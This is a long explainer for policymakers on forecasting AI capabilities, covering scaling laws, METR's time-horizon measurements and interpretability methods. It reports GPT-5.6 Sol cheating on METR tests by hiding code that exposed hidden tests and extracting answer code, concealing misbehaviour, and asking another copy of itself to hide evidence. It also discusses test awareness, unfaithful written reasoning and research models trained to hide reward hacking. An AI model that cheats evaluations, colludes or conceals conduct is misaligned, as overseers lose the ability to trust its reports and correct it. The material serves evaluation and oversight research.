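Since losses are not comparable between companies, a regulator could not use the figure of 2.2 as an alarm for other developers' models.

*ShapleyLaw* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It reports strong correlations between loss and accuracy on six English tasks, from -0.909 to -0.997, where -1 would be a perfect straight line. But Du and colleagues found a correlation of -0.903 on MMLU, one of the tests where the models had been stuck at guessing. A correlation near the weaker end of *ShapleyLaw*'s range can therefore coexist with a turning point that a forecaster would have missed.

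Part of the dispute is about the definition of "emergent." The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under one scoring rule but grows smoothly under a finer one. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the 2023 paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that doesn't fully support either side. They trained hundreds of small models of different sizes to add long numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. The training examples had numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit ones. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could do the test and one that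 mostly couldn't. As the models got bigger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained just one model at each size could, by chance, see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar in real language models. They made 80 copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset part of the network at random in each, and trained each copy on text that was 10% exam questions. One group of copies scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the required format, and another scored 25% or more, which is at least as good as guessing. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. All the copies of a model three times larger scored around or above the guessing level.

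Developers rarely train their largest models more than once because of the cost, so they see only one possible outcome. It is unclear how much luck matters in those models, since these experiments used small models and the larger of these were more consistent. But a forecast for an ability that is just coming within reach should include the chance that a particular training run fails to produce it.

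### The wrong answers matter too

On multiple-choice tests, a model can also switch from the right answer to a wrong one even as its loss on the right answer falls. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 5%. After more training, the figures are 20% and 25%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, which lowers the loss on it from 2.30 to 1.61, but the model now chooses the wrong answer.

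Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced this effect across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When they compared the right answer's probability with those of the other options, the correlation was that strong for only about 40%. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

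The Brier score did not restore the link, even though it had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper. A smooth curve is therefore not always predictable. To forecast a multiple-choice score, researchers would also need to forecast how much probability the model will give to each wrong answer, which the 2024 paper suggests may be possible.

### Newer attempts at prediction

Researchers have since tried to predict scores without assuming any particular curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs. The network uses data from the first 20% of a new run, including the model's task scores and the probabilities it gives to individual tokens, to predict the scores for the rest of the run.

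Across 66 tasks, the predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula. The formula had an advantage because the researchers gave it the true future loss. The predictor also gave ranges meant to contain the real score 80% of the time, and they did so 77.6% of the time. This is encouraging for anyone who briefs officials, since a reliable range is often more useful than a single number.

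Many scores vary little, so an error of two points is less impressive than it sounds. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from earlier runs would have been off by 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the new method. Hu and colleagues also tested whether the method could predict which of two training runs would finish with the better score. It was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the formula and 50% for a coin toss.

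The method also worked on tasks and types of model it had not seen before. But all the tests used open models of at most 12 billion parameters and tasks where the model picks from set answers, so they do not cover writing software or carrying out a long project. The method also needs data from the first 20% of a training run. It could help a company decide whether to continue a run, but a minister planning for a model two or three years away could not use it because training would not have started.

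In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters to see whether small experiments could guide large ones. They could not detect a scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Even then, estimates from separate samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged when extended far beyond it.

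To get from loss to abilities, they rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models with the same training data and the same loss have similar abilities, even when their designs differ. When they compared two designs themselves, the scores on several simple tests fitted this pattern. A developer can therefore pick the better of two designs by comparing loss, without knowing what either model will be able to do. Changing the data, as companies often do between models, breaks this connection. Lourie and colleagues conclude that without a dependable link from loss to tasks, small experiments have limited power to predict large-scale results when the data changes.

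The three people who wrote the 39% paper also worked on the neural predictor, and two of them worked on the small-scale experiments. The three papers are therefore not independent, but work by Schaeffer's and Zhao's teams also suggests that task performance is hard to predict.

### What an adviser can say about dates

The evidence is better for general improvement than for any one ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined the 46-task results from a 2024 paper titled *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. A staff member who found both papers would see "reliably" in one title and "unreliable" in the other, about the same data. Both can be right because, as Schaeffer and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper, the original team found clearer trends when it combined dozens of tests, while individual tasks could be hard to predict.

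So an adviser can reasonably say, "If developers keep improving their models as they have, I expect the next ones to do better on average across a broad set of tests. Some abilities may hardly change, and a few may improve very quickly."

Predicting when models will gain a specific ability requires much more information. If today's models get 80% of the steps right in the ten-step task discussed earlier, they would need about 93% per step to complete the whole task half the time. That would take a little over two years if accuracy rises by six percentage points a year, and more than three if it rises by four. If the task really has twenty steps, models would need nearly 97% per step, which would take over four years at four points a year. These small differences in the inputs roughly double the wait. A developer could also shorten it by training a model specifically for the task, which the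 scaling curves would not predict.

An adviser who has measured an ability across several generations of models, giving partial credit as well as full marks, can offer a range of dates for when models will acquire it and state the assumptions behind that range. If the scores have never risen above chance, there is no trend to extend, and the adviser could say, "No model we have tested can do this, and I can't tell you which will be the first." This uncertainty would be a reason to test each new model for the ability before release, since earlier models' failures are weak evidence that a new one will fail.

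## How capabilities are measured and misread

A regulator who tests each new model before release still has to interpret the results. The result policymakers are most likely to hear about is METR's time horizon. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes how investors and AI researchers study METR's chart of it, and quotes Rishi Bommasani, one of the California report's lead writers, calling the measurements "hugely influential". Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the chart is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. METR's own staff are more cautious. The writer Derek Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, saying people are "reading too much into the graph".

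### From timed people to a curve

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate.

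Next, a model with suitable tools attempts every task several times. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is 50% when t equals h. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%.

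In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the length of task it completes half the time, at 11 hours 59 minutes, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Its 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those two figures imply a slope parameter, β, of about 0.6, which can be used to calculate the rest of the curve relating success rate to task length.

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success, Claude Opus 4.6 |
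|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

For an employer who needs 99% reliability, this curve gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately, so nobody should rely on that number. But it shows how much the 12-hour figure depends on accepting failure half the time.

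The curve is also sensitive to results on very short and very long tasks. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's record improved, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The suite has too few very long tasks to constrain the curve at long task lengths.

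### The measurements of 2026

METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and re-estimated its earlier results. The first five rows below come from that update, and the last two from March and June.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
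| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The January figures for recent models are somewhat too high. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered these models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

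A model's measured time horizon can also change when METR changes its tasks. AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode from early January, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. By the end of the month, METR had switched to a larger set of tasks, which raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. The same update raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered a later GPT-4 version's by 57%.

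The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12 hours literally. To find a model's limit, testers need tasks that it fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of their hardest tasks. In January, METR's suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. In April, Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

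The human timings are noisy as well. METR estimates that four in five individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that where it had to guess the length, four in five guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than labeled, and one rough correction for this reduces Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. However, METR's average also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for those failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

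In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In November it published an update in which Kinniment and colleagues report on capabilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the tests useful.

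### A year ahead, on four trends

Policymakers usually want to know about next year's models, so advisers extend the trend. METR found that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR's earlier article *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that they might have been doubling every four months in 2024. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the forecast for one year later varies widely depending on which of these rates is used.

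| Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 206 hours |
| Four months | 96 hours |
| 131 days | 83 hours |
| 196 days | 44 hours |

The slowest trend gives a little over one working week, and the fastest gives more than five. An adviser can get either answer from METR's data by choosing where the trend begins.

METR's confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. After a year, the shorter doubling time would give 128 hours and the longer one 58. These projections differ by a factor of about two, whereas the choice of trend changes the result by a factor of nearly five. A projection from a single trend, reported with only its statistical error, can therefore look much more certain than it is.

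The starting point is even less certain than the trend. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12. If the horizon doubles every four months, after a year it would be 42 hours from the low end and 528 from the high end. Combining the lowest start with the slowest trend gives 19 hours, or about half a working week. Combining the highest start with the fastest trend gives over 1,100 hours, or more than six months of full-time work. Those extremes are unlikely, but the range is so wide that a single figure for next year's horizon deserves little trust.

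ErnestScribbler's analysis gives some reason to trust the trend more than the individual horizons, though it doesn't settle which years an adviser should include in the trend. Changing how human timings were treated moved doubling times by less than 10%. An error in these timings as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the slope would stay much the same if every task were wrong by the same proportion.

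*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason for caution about the steep stretch of the chart. The paper re-analyses data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lee gives GPT-4's horizon as four minutes and that of o1, released in December 2024, as 40 minutes, so much of that rise may have been relatively easy.

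The pace may also change again. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the January update, put recent growth at about ten times a year and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of developers' compute. But METR later studied Anthropic's internal data and found that progress there had sped up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That figure comes from Anthropic's own index of tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that it might overstate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published report, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Forecasters have to decide how to weigh this conflicting evidence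 before they extend the time-horizon trend.

### What people take the horizon to mean

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that a model's horizon is not its continuous running time, though many people think a 12-hour horizon means that the model works for 12 hours. Repeating a task does not make it longer either. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. A model with a one-hour horizon could still run all week on short tasks.

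Another mistake is to apply the horizon to every occupation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, tested models on software and research tasks. When METR looked at other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. Some of the data for these fields were weaker. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

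Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. A two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours from written instructions. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers. He concludes that the results tell us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since a model that fails tidy tasks would probably fail untidy ones too, and progress on tidy tasks is some evidence of general progress. But he is right that the horizon can't simply be converted into an estimate of jobs replaced.

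*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from internal records that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. By comparison, METR's curve for Opus 4.6, a model from February, predicts a 66% success rate on four-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the models, the tasks and the methods of estimating task length all differ.

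In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such company data prove METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do in practice. The data support him on the level of ability, but they also show success rates at least doubling within seven months, so they don't suggest that progress on real work has stalled. Naam makes a stronger point about the rate of progress, finding that the length of task OpenAI's agents could manage at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart would predict.

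People also misread the 50% as an even chance on each task, which would mean that a second attempt often succeeds where the first failed. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the attempt would help only with the last group, and a manager may not know in advance which group a task belongs to.

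Press reports add further confusion when they treat a doubling in task length as a doubling in ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. If the next model had twice Opus 4.6's horizon and a curve of the same steepness, the chance of completing a 12-hour task would rise from 50% to 60%. That is a useful improvement, but few people would call it twice as good. Officials may also read conflicting rates for the same chart. Newsroom America says that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, although the 2025 paper gives seven.

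### Three horizons for one model

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on its standard set-up. In some submissions, the model included concealed code that revealed how the hidden tests worked. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time-horizon estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

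| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheat as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success overstates that ability if it couldn't have. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three results a robust measurement. Based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, it concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

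Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* translates METR's largest figure into nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A campaigner or a company could quote either that number or METR's figure of 11.3 hours and cite METR correctly. Policymakers should therefore ask how the testers treated cheating before comparing one model's score with another's.

Readers should also ask who controlled the report. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

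The testing set-up can matter as much as the scoring. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with the standard software used for every company's models, and 95% with software its developer designed for it. The model is the same both times, so the difference wouldn't represent progress. The lower score would be better for comparing companies, and the higher one would be closer to what the model can do with software suited to it.

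### Why a failed test doesn't prove inability

If testers tried that model only with the standard software, they might conclude that it could not solve 40% of the puzzles. Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and effort that bring out a model's best performance. METR does this on a small separate set of tasks before the main test. It chooses the software that connects the model to its tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Afterwards, it checks whether the model had a large enough token budget to finish.

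Small, unintended differences in set-up can affect results. When METR ran the same tasks on its old testing software and on its replacement, GPT-4o and o3 both did significantly better on the old software. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes on the old software and 6.0 minutes on the new. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the two models were sensitive to the set-up, including the prompts. On the enlarged task suite, the differences were very small.

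Chance can also hide an ability. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, there is a 53% chance that it will fail all six attempts in METR's current procedure. More attempts reduce this risk, but even 100 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 3%. An attacker who could try 100 times at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that attempts are independent and that failure does the attacker little harm, which isn't true of every crime.

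Even a long run of failures can't rule out that a better method would succeed. Someone may find one months later, or combine the model with a tool that didn't exist at the time of the test. A regulator who receives a reassuring result therefore needs to know which tools the model had, how many attempts it made, how much compute it could use, and how hard the testers tried to make it succeed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited chain of thought and a guide to setting up its coding software. Testers without that help might record failures that the developer could have avoided.

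### Leaked tasks and faulty ones

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability if its training text included the test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer without being able to solve a similar problem.

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so METR also calculated its results without them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine-learning tasks. On several of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time, while its predecessor had succeeded in half or fewer of its attempts.

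METR doesn't think the tasks had leaked into Opus 4.6's training data, although the result looks suspicious. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of them, simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and the model is good at this kind of task in general. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a time-horizon estimate. Outsiders can't fully rule out a leak without seeing the training data, which Anthropic keeps private.

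A developer can gain an advantage on a test without having the answers. *how to game the metr plot* points out that in 2025, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, METR's data contained only 14 tasks of that length. The topics of those tasks were public. A company that trained its model on those topics, even for ordinary commercial reasons, could raise the model's horizon without making it much better at other work.

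Tasks can also be faulty. In its January update, METR removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and revised another 53. It had found confusing instructions, tasks that a model could easily pass by cheating, and scoring errors. Some of the revisions only corrected the estimate of how long a person would take. A faulty task can lower a model's score by failing work that was done properly, or raise it by passing work that wasn't. METR deserves credit for publishing its corrections, and officials have more reason to be wary of a benchmark for which none have ever been reported.

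### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In June, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and described the model as having substantial awareness of its situation. Such a model might put its effort into satisfying the scoring software, in which case the score may overstate what it can do for a customer. It might also behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use, so the test may miss harmful tendencies.

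METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but OpenAI detected incidents and reported them to METR, which suggests that its monitoring could also catch more serious problems. METR would be more worried if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In one of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

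A clean result could come from a safer model or from one that is better at hiding. METR says testers can't distinguish the two with a traditional evaluation before release, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

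## What is not known about how models work inside

Looking inside a model that passed its safety tests might show whether it is safe or hiding its behaviour. The claim legislators often hear, that this is hopeless because "nobody understands how these systems work", combines four questions with very different answers.

| Question about a model | State of knowledge |
|---|---|
| What is it made of, and how did the developer train it? | The developer knows exactly |
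| How often does it do a certain thing under stated conditions? | Testers can measure this |
| Which internal steps produced a given answer? | Researchers can find some of the steps, for some answers |
| Is a harmful ability or aim absent? | Nobody can yet verify this |

A developer has the model's code, a record of how it was trained and all its parameters, often called weights. The developer can copy the model perfectly and record every calculation that leads to an answer. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told VentureBeat that the inside of a model is "just a bunch of numbers" (*Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*).

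Researchers can have every number in a model without knowing what those numbers do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, gives the example of a small model that learned to add as on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The researchers had the complete model, but they had to investigate it separately to learn that its method was based on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern down into waves.

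Testing shows how models behave, but it can miss things, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Interpretability researchers try to answer the last two questions in the table. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do", though researchers do understand a few of them.

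### Probes

As a model processes text, each of its units takes a value, called its activation. A probe is a simple program that researchers train to recognise a concept from these values. To build one for false statements, they would label sentences as true or false, record the activations each sentence produces, and find the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two groups. They would then test the probe on sentences of a different kind, in case it had learned some accidental feature of the first set.

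A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought of and can label. It also detects correlation, so it may pick up information that is present in the activations but has no effect on the model's answer. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should test by other means.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a related method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which needs no labelled examples. For each word or word-piece in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculate which pattern of activations makes the model more likely to produce it, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They can then list the words that the model's activations favour most at any point in its processing.

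In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied out a sentence. They tested 40 concepts, and the concept nearly always appeared in the lens anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials, compared with 17% for the same model before post-training. Gurnee and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the model had noticed its own failure, because the instruction itself might have produced the words.

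### Learned features

A single unit in a model usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to study a model one unit at a time. The leading explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have units by spreading each concept across many units. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second, simpler network to describe the model's activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas".

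Researchers can check a dictionary by replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's description of them and measuring how much worse the model performs. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, its loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. In the earlier worked example for Chinchilla, a tenfold difference in compute changed the loss by only about 0.05. A dictionary can therefore raise average loss only slightly and still leave out much of what separates one generation of models from the next.

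What a dictionary omits depends partly on the text it was trained on. Dictionaries trained on ordinary text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one. If a regulator searches a dictionary for a dangerous concept and finds nothing, the reason may be the texts the researchers used rather than the model itself.

### Tracing a circuit

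Features show what a model represents at one moment, and circuit tracing tries to show how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a "replacement model", in which features stand in for part of the original network. The researchers run a prompt through it and draw a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. The full graph can have millions of connections, so they keep only about a tenth of the features, which loses roughly 20% of the behaviour the full graph explained.

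*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, using 30 million features. The team asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". The model also used a shortcut to the answer alongside this two-step route.

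The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and even in those, they say, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Ameisen and colleagues measured coverage differently, by checking how often the replacement model's first choice for the next word matched that of the original, a small test model with 18 layers. The two matched on 50% of prompts, excluding the easiest predictions and those the original got wrong.

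Circuit tracing also doesn't explain attention, the part of a model that moves information between words. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because something had marked B as correct, but not how the model had identified 1945.

Another failure matters more for safety. The researchers disguised a request for password-stealing software by scrambling its letters and capitals, and the model refused. They could not trace what led to the refusal because nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was unexplained error. The replacement model probably copies the original poorly on text unlike its training data, and people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write that kind of text.

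### Changing activations to test a cause

A circuit graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change the activations in the original model and see whether the answer changes as predicted. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin would not have changed its answers in this way.

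Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test on a larger scale. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in one of 14 categories, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the J-lens pattern for the item it had chosen, such as soccer, with the pattern for another, such as rugby. The new item reached the model's top five candidate answers in 88% of trials.

Gurnee and colleagues then split a fuller representation of each concept into the part that J-lens patterns could express and the rest. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, yet swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. So a small part of a model's internal activity largely controls what it reports. But the model could still write fluently with this part suppressed, which means that much of its routine processing happens in activity the lens can't read.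 At any layer, the part the lens can read makes up at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have subjective experience, and *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work, says the result doesn't show whether they do. An official could easily misread the research as showing that Anthropic has found a conscious machine, because the researchers compare their finding to a theory of human consciousness, and Anthropic's plain-language account, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), opens with what readers can notice in their own minds.

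### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Policymakers can read a model's chain of thought, but the written steps may not match the model's internal ones. Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to compare the two in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The steps matched on an easy calculation, but when a problem needed the cosine of a large number, the model wrote down a value and the tracing showed no sign that it had calculated it.

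The researchers then added a remark from the user, who claimed to have got 4 as the answer. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by five. The graph showed the model working backwards from the user's answer to a cosine of 0.8, because 5 × 0.8 = 4. The written steps ran forwards, as if the model had calculated the cosine first. A few examples like these are enough to show that written reasoning can be misleading, but not to show how often it is.

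Gurnee and colleagues found something similar with opinions. They recorded which of two outcomes Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then started its answer with the other choice. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens. In its written answer, though, the model argued for the choice it had been given in 88% of cases and never for its original preference. When they started an answer with a factual error or an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preference, it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time. These were short answers rather than long chains of thought, but they show that a model can give fluent reasons for a choice someone else made.

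There is still good reason to read the chain of thought, especially on long tasks. A model can perform only a fixed number of internal steps before it produces the next word, so a calculation that needs more steps than the model has layers must pass through written text at some point. A short calculation can stay out of the text. Gurnee and colleagues observed Claude Sonnet 4.5 working out 3² − 2 while it copied an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", but neither word appeared in the text. A plan that takes hours to carry out is harder to keep out of the text, although the written steps might still disguise its purpose.

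In 2026, developers generally describe the chain of thought as useful for catching misbehaviour but not as a complete or reliable account of why a model acted as it did. A regulator should take it seriously if a model writes that it intends to cheat, but the absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the model will not cheat.

### Searching for a hidden aim

To find out whether interpretability can detect a harmful aim, researchers build models that have one. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that an earlier team had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Its bad behaviour had spread beyond those tasks, and safety training had then made it behave well in ordinary chats but not on coding work. They gave 40 routine coding requests, such as writing a function to check credit-card numbers, to this model and to a normal version. Words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were prominent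 in the J-lens at the start of the cheating model's answers and almost entirely absent from the normal version's. On requests unrelated to code, the lens showed nothing unusual in either model.

Another model had learned to exploit biases in the software that scored its answers during training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but never in the J-lens of a normal version. An older method, the logit lens, showed neither word in the same model at the same points, so someone who had used only that method might have concluded that the model didn't have this problem.

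These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and could choose which words to count. A regulator examining a new model would not know which words to choose. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that their lens is enough to monitor a model's aims. A habit that training has reinforced strongly enough might run automatically, outside the part of the model that the lens can read, and a plan might depend on a concept for which the model has no single word.

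The researchers also used interventions on models that recognise when they are being tested. When they suppressed signs in the J-lens that a model had identified a scenario as fake, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour it had otherwise concealed. Testers can try this when they distrust a clean result. A model that still behaves well has passed a harder test, but it could still have a hidden aim.

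### What would count as assurance

Some researchers expect interpretability to eventually provide that assurance. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic says that seeing a model's mechanisms lets people check whether it is aligned with human values, though it counts this research among its highest-risk investments. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that better tools could reveal when a model deliberately underperforms in a test, or help investigate the incidents that developers must report under the EU's AI Act. More speculatively, they say such tools might be used to check whether countries are complying with an AI treaty.

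Others doubt that this will happen in time. Sharkey and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that interpretability had produced few tools that anyone used to make leading systems safer, and that its methods did not yet outperform approaches that ignore a model's insides. They added that researchers had mostly traced circuits for tasks chosen because they were simple, which makes the general problem look easier than it is. The research also lags behind new models. Claude 3.5 Haiku was five months old when the circuit-tracing papers came out, and it was not Anthropic's strongest model.

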